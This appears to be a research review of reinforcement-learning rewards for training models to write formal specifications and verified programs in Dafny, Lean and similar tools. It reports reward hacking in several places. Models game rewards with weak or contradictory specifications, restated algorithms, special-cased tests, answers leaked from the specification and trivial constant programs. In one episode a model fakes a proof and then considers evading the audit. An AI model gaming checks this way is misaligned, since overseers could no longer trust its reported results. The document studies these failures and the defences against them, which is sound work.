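Removing the gate produced by far the highest rejection rate, 29.42%, and the worst verification, with fewer than 1.72% of attempts verified. The evaluation also counts rejections by unverified specifications, so at least 27.7 of the 29.42 percentage points came from specifications without a proof.

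Some of those specifications may have been true and missing only an invariant. But without the gate, the reward did not favor true specifications over false ones. The contradictory postcondition `m > 5 && m < 3` rejects every output, so it would earn 0.70, the most any answer could earn under this reward. The gate therefore adds an incentive to verify and also stops the model from earning test credit with false clauses.

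The model trained without tests still had a higher rejection rate than the fine-tuned model, but this may be because more of its answers compiled, not because the verification reward alone strengthened its specifications. If its answers compiled as often as those of the model trained on all four terms (78%), its average rejection rate per compiling answer would have fallen from 26.8% to 24.5%. With the full reward, that average rose to 28.5%. A small decline would fit the weakening of specifications seen in Re:Form's verification-only runs.

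Each variant seems to have been trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The effect of removing the gate is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it.

### AuXSpec pays for the first failure

In AuXSpec, Wang and colleagues train a model to write specifications from problem descriptions. The reward is a single value set by the first stage that an answer fails, rather than a sum of terms. The table shows these values and how often each outcome occurred while the 27-billion-parameter model was training to write and repair specifications.

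| First stage failed | Reward | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | 0 | 0.3% |
| Compilation | 0.1 | 29.2% |
| Running the tests | 0.2 | 17.0% |
| Matching the given tests | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Judge for restated algorithms | 0.1 | 7.7% |
| Judgement of overall quality | 0.4 | 17.2% |
| None, but the specification lists candidate answers | 0.4 | 1.9% |
| None | 1 | 24.7% |

The remaining 1% of attempts broke one of the rules against cheating described below.

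A specification that restates the algorithm but passes all its tests receives a reward of 0.1, less than the 0.2 for a specification that fails a test. Under SpecRL, by contrast, if Max verified against `m == MaxOf(xs[..])`, where `MaxOf` repeats the loop's computation, the specification would reject every negative test and receive the full reward.

The intermediate values matter because the fine-tuned models rarely passed every stage. Each group contained 16 attempts at the same task. Among the groups for writing specifications, 37% had no passing attempt in the 27-billion-parameter run and 47% had none in the 9-billion-parameter run. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model would have learned nothing from these groups, because every attempt would have scored zero. With the staged reward, scores differed within 87.9% and 86.2% of these groups, respectively.

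This shows that the staged reward gave the models a learning signal more often, but whether they learned the right thing depends on the reward values.

### How much should a restated algorithm earn?

An answer has a positive advantage exactly when its reward is above its group's mean. The same reward can therefore encourage an answer in a low-scoring group and discourage it in a high-scoring one.

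Suppose one attempt does not compile (0.1), one fails a test (0.2) and one restates the algorithm. The fourth either fails on overall quality (0.4) or passes everything (1). The restated algorithm then has these advantages:

| Value of a restated algorithm | No attempt passes | One attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.82 | −0.66 |
| 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.28 |

At 0.3, training would encourage restated algorithms on the problems where the model has yet to find a good specification.

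Wang and colleagues checked this by replaying their training data. They took the attempts recorded during training, changed the value of one outcome and recalculated the advantages, without training a new model. At 0.1, restated algorithms had a negative average advantage regardless of how many attempts in the group had passed. At 0.3, the average was positive in groups with no passing attempt. (AuXSpec's use of the batch's standard deviation changes only the size of an advantage, not its sign.)

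The effect was similar for answers that altered the given tests. In the repair tasks, 0.8% of these answers had a positive advantage at the chosen value of 0.1, but 58.3% would have had one at 0.2.

Choosing values by replay takes little compute, but a replay shows only how a different reward would have scored attempts from the original run. A model trained with the value at 0.3 would have started to write different specifications, and the replay can't show how training would have continued from there.

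In the training run without judges, a restated algorithm that passed the tests earned the full reward. The share of restated specifications among the model's evaluation samples grew from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. This confirms that they spread when the reward favours them, but the incentive was so strong that the result is little evidence of what would happen at 0.3.

### When partial credit stops helping

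AuXSpec also gives partial credit to specifications that list candidate answers. Suppose the task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, where a subsequence keeps some elements in their original order. Three specifications could be:

- *Declarative:* some increasing subsequence has length r, and no increasing subsequence is longer.
- *Listing candidates:* build a list of all the subsequences. Some increasing one in that list has length r, and none is longer.
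- *Restated algorithm:* go through the elements one by one, computing the longest increasing subsequence that ends at each, and set r to the largest result.

The first two forms are equally strong. Wang and colleagues prefer the first, so they give the second a credit of 0.4 instead of 1. In their replay, training with this partial credit encouraged the second form when few attempts passed and discouraged it once 3 of the 16 did. With full credit, training would not have discouraged it until 14 attempts passed.

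During the 27-billion-parameter run, the share of otherwise acceptable specifications that listed candidates fell from 17.0% to 2.8%. The reward was designed to produce this drop, but no comparison run gave such specifications full credit, so the effect of the 0.4 weight itself is uncertain. The repair tasks probably contributed too. When the model started from a specification that listed candidates, 74.1% of repair rounds produced a declarative one that passed every stage.

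The decline is a change in the specifications' form and does not show that they became stronger. Measuring it also relies on a language-model judge to tell the forms apart.

AuXSpec's coding tasks show how partial credit can fail. A correct but slow program earned a reward of 0.5. In the 27-billion-parameter run, the share of correct programs that were slow rose from 14.5% in the first 20 steps to 67.4% in steps 81 to 100, then fell to 0.4% by the end. In the 9-billion-parameter run, 30.4% were still slow at the end.

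Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the other programs in each group. In the smaller model's run, 71.7% of the slow programs came from groups with no fast, correct program, so 0.5 was often a relatively good score. For the larger model, the figure was 48.4%. The smaller model's run also had no repair tasks that started from slow programs, which may explain some of the difference.

Partial credit for weak specifications could work the same way. The upper bound on Max earns 0.625 in SpecRL, and training will keep encouraging it if the model never verifies anything stronger. Whether a given weight helps the model progress to stronger specifications or keeps it writing weak ones therefore depends on the model and the problem, and a weight that works for a large model may hold back a smaller one.

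### Rules against hard-coded tests

AuXSpec's model sees the tests in its prompt and copies them into its own Lean file, which makes several kinds of cheating possible. Wang and colleagues added rules for the ones they anticipated:

| Shortcut | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Treating the test inputs as special cases | reward of 0 |
| Writing a precondition that excludes a test value | reward of 0 |
| Copying the given tests into the program | reward of 0 |
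| Returning a faulty answer unchanged when asked to repair it | reward of 0 |
| Altering a given test | reward of 0.1 |
| Adding tests that check nothing, such as `#guard true` | these tests do not count, and too few real tests means a reward of 0.1 |
| Avoiding a check with an unproved axiom or a blank proof | counts as a compilation failure, 0.1 |

(The last rule exempts the two theorems whose proofs the task deliberately leaves blank.)

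An answer that special-cases the tests scores 0, below the 0.1 given to one that fails to compile, so training should not favour special-casing over an honest failure.

In the specification tasks, the rules caught special-cased or copied tests in 0.17% of the larger model's attempts and 0.08% of the smaller model's. In the coding tasks, the figures were 0.66% and 1.41%. These low rates could mean that the rules discouraged cheating or that they failed to detect it. The rules would probably not be enough alone, because the model trained without judges learned to pass by repeating the given tests as its specification.

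SpecRL avoids most of these shortcuts by hiding its tests, which it can afford to do because its model sees the finished code.

### How Re:Form's specifications changed

Yan and colleagues examined what Re:Form's models wrote after being trained to write specifications for existing code. They sampled 128 attempts per program from the fine-tuned model and 128 from the same model after reinforcement learning, mostly using the 3-billion-parameter version.

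The trained model combined clauses that the fine-tuned model had written in separate attempts. Most of the fine-tuned model's attempts contained only some of the postconditions that would verify. In one example, none of its 128 attempts contained all of them, but the trained model included them all in one answer. For Max, this would be like going from some answers with only the upper bound and others with only membership to one answer with both. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning had taught the model fixed combinations of clauses.

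They also looked for *novel* postconditions, which rule out something that no combination of the earlier clauses does. They joined all the postconditions from the fine-tuned model's 128 attempts into one condition, Post_128, and asked Dafny to prove

(Post_128 ∧ Pre_gen) ⇔ (Post_128 ∧ Pre_gen ∧ Post_gen)

Pre_gen and Post_gen are the trained model's precondition and postcondition, and ∧ means "and". The new postcondition adds nothing if the two sides are equivalent, so it counts as novel only when Dafny cannot prove that they are. This excludes rephrasings, trivial clauses and new combinations of old clauses, provided Dafny can prove the equivalence. In the Max example, an answer with both the upper bound and membership would not be novel, but one that also required −1 for an empty array could be.

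For about 8% of programs, at least one of the trained model's 128 attempts contained a novel postcondition. A single attempt would probably contain one less than 8% of the time.

The measure can overcount or undercount new ideas. If Dafny fails to prove a true equivalence, an old idea counts as new. If any of the 128 earlier attempts contained a false clause, Post_128 may rule out too much, and a new idea may not count.

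The novelty check also lacks a useful baseline. The fine-tuned model scores zero, apparently because the check compares the model's attempts with themselves. A second set of 128 attempts from that model would show how much novelty comes from sampling again.

For example, the trained model wrote a novel postcondition for a method that multiplies each number in a list by `k` or by 4, depending on a setting called `selective`, and stores the result in the output's `r` field. The postcondition requires each result to equal the matching input times the factor set by `selective`.

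That requirement had never appeared as a postcondition in the fine-tuned model's attempts. But Yan and colleagues note that the matching loop invariant, which states the same fact about the elements processed so far, had appeared, so the fine-tuned model could already express the relationship. After training, the model also wrote it in the postcondition, where callers can use it. This makes the specification stronger, but the model need not have discovered anything new about the program.

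### Keeping the gate but removing its reward

One variant was rewarded for programs that compiled and for specifications that matched or beat the reference, but received no separate reward for verifying. More than 17% of its programs had a novel postcondition. Its programs verified somewhat less often than the main model's but more often than the fine-tuned model's, and its specifications matched or beat the reference about as often as the main model's.

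SpecRL's model did much worse at verification when trained without the verification term, probably because that run also lacked the gate, so unproved specifications could earn the test reward. In Re:Form, the comparison reward presumably still required a passing proof. If so, removing the separate verification reward takes away the credit for a weak specification that merely verifies, without rewarding false ones.

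If so, it may be best to make verification a condition for any reward but add little or no reward for verification itself. The drawback is that fewer attempts would earn any reward early in training. The evidence comes from projects with different models and rewards, so only a direct comparison could confirm that this arrangement is best.

Yan and colleagues attribute the better specifications to exploration. In their results, the share of programs with a novel postcondition correlated strongly with the share with a specification at least as strong as the reference (0.86 to 0.97, depending on the model). But each data point appears to represent a different number of attempts per program. Both shares count a program if at least one attempt succeeds, so both rise with more attempts, and a strong correlation would be likely even if neither caused the other.

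Their diversity measurements also fit the explanation poorly. They used a separate model to convert each postcondition into a vector, then measured how widely the vectors spread. The verification-only model scored 5,497 and the comparison-trained model scored 5,493, but the comparison-trained model's specifications matched or beat the reference much more often (44.7% against 30.7% on a single attempt).

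### Text after the program

Yan and colleagues added an entropy bonus in some runs to keep the attempts varied. The bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over more possible next words. They paired it with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

Training with the bonus had the unintended effect of making the model keep writing after the end of a complete Dafny program. The share of answers that did this rose from about 1% in the fine-tuned model to about 80%. In one example, the model added a comment saying that the program prints "Hello World!". The model wrote this extra text after the specification, so it cannot be reasoning that helped with it. Yan and colleagues suggest that the bonus just encouraged the model to produce more text. Adding random words at the end is an easy way to increase entropy without risking the proof.

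Adding both the bonus and the penalty lowered how often the models matched or beat the reference on a single attempt, from 55.3% to 53.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 40.4% to 31.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The bonus also made training unstable, and runs tended to collapse after about 100 steps.

The bonus helped when the model had many attempts. Without it, the trained 3-billion-parameter model could not beat the best of 16 attempts by the fine-tuned model. With it, the trained model outperformed the fine-tuned one even when both had 128 attempts. The bonus therefore seems worthwhile if the verifier can choose among many answers, but less so if the user wants only one.

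### Do the models understand programs better?

The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its understanding. Re:Form's models wrote no reasoning before their answers, yet their specifications improved. AuXSpec's models did write reasoning. During training, the larger model's reasoning for a specification shrank from about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 400, while the smaller model's grew from 1,700 to 4,600, and both models became far more successful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model needs less explicit reasoning, but the lengths alone aren't enough to show this.

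Better evidence would come from cases where copying the code gives the wrong specification. Yan and colleagues tried six examples based on common Python bugs. Dafny verified the trained model's specification in three of them and rejected the program in the other three because it did not meet the condition the model had written. For a faulty absolute-value or maximum function, for instance, the model stated what the function should do, so the proof failed.

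This is what a user would want, and it suggests the model can use its knowledge of what such functions are for. But six examples cannot show how often it does so or whether reinforcement learning improved this ability.

The reward may discourage faithful specifications, because the verifier rejects them when the program has a bug. Under SpecRL's weights, such a specification earns 0.20, while one that describes the bug exactly can earn 1. In the joint task, the model could also earn 1 by repairing the program, but it would earn just as much by changing the specification to match the bug.

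## Is it enough to fix the specification before the model writes the code?

One way to stop a model from fitting the specification to its own code is to have a person or another system supply the specification. The model then writes only the code and the proof, and the reward penalises any change to the specification. Huang and colleagues do the reverse in SpecRL, where they hold the code fixed.

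Freezing the specification stops the model from dropping a clause or narrowing a precondition to make the proof easier. But it doesn't fix faults already in the specification, and these matter more here than in SpecRL, where the code is already correct. If the frozen postcondition for Max were only `m >= -1`, a program that always returned 0 would earn the full reward.

### Constants and leaked answers

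This happened in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan's May 2026 master's thesis at MIT. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems and tested it on 265 others. Each problem had a description, an automatically translated Dafny specification and an empty method body for the model to fill in.

The reward was 1 for a program that passed verification and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. It was 0 for any answer that changed the precondition or postcondition, used `assume false`, or switched verification off.

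The average reward on the test problems rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1% at the best checkpoint, and ended at 53.9%. Because the reward includes partial credit, the share of programs that verified at the best checkpoint was somewhere between 53% and 58%.

Tan then examined the model's answers to five test problems over the course of training. They had become short and repetitive. For a problem called Cowbell Packing, the model's whole contribution was the line inside the braces (some names are changed here):

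```
method PackCowbells(n: int, k: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, sizes)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computes the answer, and the model called it. In simplified form:

```
function RemainingArea(width: int, length: int): int
{
  width * length - width - length + 1
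}

method FarmArea(width: int, length: int) returns (area: int)
  ensures area == RemainingArea(width, length)
{
  area := RemainingArea(width, length);
}
```

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but the faults are different. The Cowbell specification is weak, and the program is useless. The farm specification is strong, because it accepts exactly one output, and the program returns that output. But it gives away the solution, so the model earns the reward without working anything out. Marking the function as `ghost`, which restricts it to verification, would stop the program from calling it, but the model could still copy the formula.

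### Filtering the tasks

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 score 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well each specification matched its description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Only 1,149 passed the filter. Of the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection used in the first experiment, 196 passed.

| Training run | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one attempt, original tasks | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
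| 7 billion parameters, one attempt, filtered tasks | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| 30 billion parameters, up to four attempts, filtered tasks | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The first two rows give the average reward, and the last gives the share of tasks verified within four attempts. The thesis abstract describes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those are the final results of two different models. The larger model improved from 5.4% to 31.1%.

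The lower scores on the filtered tasks don't reveal how much of the original gain came from shortcuts, because the filter also removed easy tasks with sound specifications. They do show a cost of cleaning the data. GRPO needs groups with mixed results. If each of K attempts succeeds with probability p, and only success earns anything, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

If the model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 15%. If it solves the task 0.3% of the time, the chance is about 2%. Many of the easy successes had come from weak specifications, so removing those specifications left the model with fewer successes to learn from.

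The larger model could read the verifier's errors between attempts, but it rarely used them well. In 320 logged test episodes, it succeeded 90 times, and 87 of those successes came on the first attempt. After a failed first attempt in training, it often replaced its program with a nearly empty one.

### How an audit protects the specification

Ma and colleagues address the shortage of signal with a more detailed reward. Their model gets up to 20 turns per task, in which it can run the verifier, read the errors, execute the program and submit answers, and the best submission counts.

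An audit extracts the specification from every submitted program and compares it with the original clause by clause. A submission may reformat or reorder the clauses, but may not add, drop or alter any. The audit also looks for assumptions, unproved lemmas and other constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof, unless the task's author put them there.

The score of a submission is

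s = Ω − 1·[specification changed] − 3·[proof faked] + 2·[verified with a genuine proof]

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An answer with a changed specification cannot earn the bonus. The first term, Ω, gives partial credit for the facts the verifier has to prove, which Ma and colleagues sort into categories such as postconditions, array bounds and loop invariants. If a task has N_c facts to prove in category c, and the verifier reports e_c failures there, then

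r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

and Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

summed over the categories that the task uses. When the model writes code, postconditions have a weight of 1, while invariants have a weight of 0.25.

For Max with the full three-clause specification, removing the body leaves three postconditions to prove. An attempt that proves two of them has Ω = 2/3, and one that proves all three scores 3 with the bonus. This partial credit is safe only because the specification is frozen. If the model could edit it, deleting the unproved clause would raise Ω from 2/3 to 1. Freezing therefore also makes it safe to give credit to an honest attempt that lacks one invariant, the kind of attempt that SpecRL's reward discouraged in the earlier examples.

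| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Faked proof | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues also train a separate model to write only auxiliary annotations for correct code, then freeze it. When the main model submits a program, the frozen model rewrites the annotations. The version with the higher score counts, so a bad rewrite can't lower the main model's score.

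### What the audited training achieved

They tested a 35-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks. One came from DafnyBench and the other from real issues in Python projects, for which Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had built Nagini specifications in *SWE-Proof*. Nagini is a verifier for Python. The table shows the share of held-out tasks for which the model wrote code and a proof that passed both the verifier and the audit.

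| Tasks | Before | After | After, without the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 66.1% | 93.5% | 88.7% |
| SWE-Proof | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |

On DafnyBench, a pass-or-fail reward in the same set-up reached only 71.0%, so most of the gain depends on the partial credit. The perfect score on SWE-Proof calls for some caution, because scores of 56.3% and 87.5% aren't possible on a held-out set of 109 tasks, though they would be possible with 32. The results also come from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, which tends to inflate them slightly.

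A larger caveat is that the audit checks whether the specification has changed, not whether it was good. In the earlier test by Zeng and colleagues, only 43% of DafnyBench programs had specifications that provably determined the output. A program that exploits a weak specification still counts as a success here, so the 93.5% verified rate may overstate how many programs do what their authors intended.

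SWE-Proof allows an outside check because each issue also has ordinary tests that the model never sees. In another experiment, the model had to submit a patch for the real repository along with its Nagini program. After training, 88.1% of the Nagini programs verified, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the tests, up from 59.6%. The verifier doesn't examine the patch, so some failures may come from a mismatch between the patch and the Nagini program rather than from the specification.

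A faulty specification can also encourage cheating. In one episode, no program could meet the specification. The model worked this out, then completed the proof with an unchecked assumption. The verifier accepted the proof, but the audit penalised it. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. Such attempts became rare during training, with failed audits falling to near zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions on SWE-Proof. But the audit checks for a list of forbidden constructs, so it can't catch any that aren't listed.

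### Proving that a task contradicts itself

It would be better to find impossible tasks before training on them. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, detect one kind, coding tasks whose description and tests cannot both be satisfied. They designed the check to run before a coding agent starts work, but it could also screen training data.

One model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output. A second model translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the function to the translated tests, and Lean checks whether the function fails any of them. If the function fails a test, every program that agrees with it must fail that test too.

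In one example, the task description requires Django, a web framework, to print years with four digits. Biyani and Dvijotham used a version of the task with a corrupted test that has "001" as the expected output for the year 1. The Lean function returns "0001", and Lean proves that this differs from the expected output just by evaluating the function.

They ran this check on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, each with one corrupted test, and on the original versions to measure false alarms.

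| Model | Conflicts detected | Of all tasks, proved in Lean | Wrongly cleared | False alarms on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 12.0% |

The remaining corrupted tasks were inconclusive. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged each task directly, with a majority vote over five answers, it detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard (60.2%) and raised fewer false alarms (2.3%). But it wrongly cleared the other 39.8% of corrupted tasks. With the same model, SpecGuard's main advantage is that it usually leaves a doubtful task undecided. Discarding the undecided tasks as well would remove about 92% of the corrupted tasks and about 24% of the sound ones. That may be worthwhile when tasks are plentiful, but Dafny tasks are in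 short supply.

Corrupted tests may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard detected nine and proved eight.

The Lean proof applies to the translations, which may not match the original texts. In a manual audit of 60 proved conflicts, 52 had faithful translations, 2 had weak ones and 6 were spurious. One proof was valid but never used the test's expected value, because the connecting code reported a failure whatever that value was. Writing the intended behaviour as a function also assumes one correct output per input, so SpecGuard could report a conflict between two acceptable answers.

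SpecGuard would not catch the Cowbell specification, because every correct program satisfies `result >= 0` and it contradicts nothing in the description. Catching a weak specification takes a different check, such as trying to verify Silva and colleagues' mutant that returns a default value, which would have exposed this one with a single proof. Similarly, one could use the right-hand side of the farm method's postcondition as the method's body to find tasks whose specifications contain the answer.

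### Who writes the frozen specification?

For SWE-Proof, a model wrote each specification while looking at the correct patch, the original bug and the tests. The corrected code then had to verify against the specification, while the buggy code and most mutants of the corrected code had to fail. As a further check, other models tried to write incorrect programs that verified. Because this process needs a correct solution to start from, it can turn solved problems into training data but can't supply a specification for a new request.

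Ma, Mikek and colleagues measured what such a specification is worth by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve the same 500 issues with different kinds of help:

| Help given | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the SWE-Proof specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

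The ranges cover three verification systems. A good specification helped a great deal, even after accounting for what it reveals about the bug's location, but a specification the model wrote for itself didn't help at all.

In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of Claude's specifications passed an audit by other models. The most common fault was leaving out some of the functions the issue involved (42.5%), while few specifications were too weak on the functions they covered (3.9%). A program could be verified against an incomplete specification and still get the rest of the task wrong.

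The best argument against relying only on frozen specifications is that a model that never writes a specification gets no reward for learning what one should cover. That decision is the harder part for the strongest models. Training on frozen specifications teaches them to write code and proofs, which they already do well when the specification is good. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.3% of the held-out SWE-Proof tasks without this training.

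The difficulty depends on the task. On VERINA's short, self-contained problems, Biyani and Dvijotham found that 180 of 187 generated specifications were provably equivalent to the human-written ones. For such code, a model could probably write most of the frozen specifications itself.

### Separating the two jobs

Another option is to have different models write the specification and the proof. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to propose Verus specifications and trains another, the solver, to write code and proofs for them. The proposer's weights stay fixed. It receives a prompt containing earlier specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded on them, and has to write a new one of a given difficulty.

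After training on these proposals, a solver with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 25.3% of its first attempts at 78 unseen tasks, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained only on the original specifications. The additional specifications clearly helped, although nobody had checked that they were strong, only that Verus accepted them as well formed. In the paper's example, a sorting function's postcondition requires the result to be sorted. If it requires nothing else, a program that returns an empty list will pass.

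The proposer has no incentive to weaken its specifications, because it gets no reward when the solver succeeds. Rewarding it for the solver's success would bring back the pressure towards vacuous specifications, while rewarding it for the solver's failure would favour specifications that no program can meet. Its reward would have to come from something other than the proof, such as the negative tests, references and judges described earlier.

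The same division could work with a single model. For Max, the model would first write only the specification, and negative tests would score it. Once accepted, the specification would be frozen, much as AuXSpec's data pipeline freezes each part it accepts. The model would then write the code and proof under an audit like that of Ma and colleagues. The reward for the proof would apply only to the code and annotations, so a hard proof would not train the model to write weaker specifications.

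The drawback is that an accepted specification may turn out to be impossible to meet. The model should then have an honest way to reopen it, but "I could not prove this" is too easy an excuse. A stricter rule would require a proof that some allowed input has no acceptable output:

∃x. Pre(x) ∧ ∀y. ¬Post(x, y)

For example, a specification might require Max to return an element of the array but allow an empty array as input. With the empty array as x, the verifier could confirm that no value of m satisfies the specification. A specification that is only hard to prove would stay frozen.
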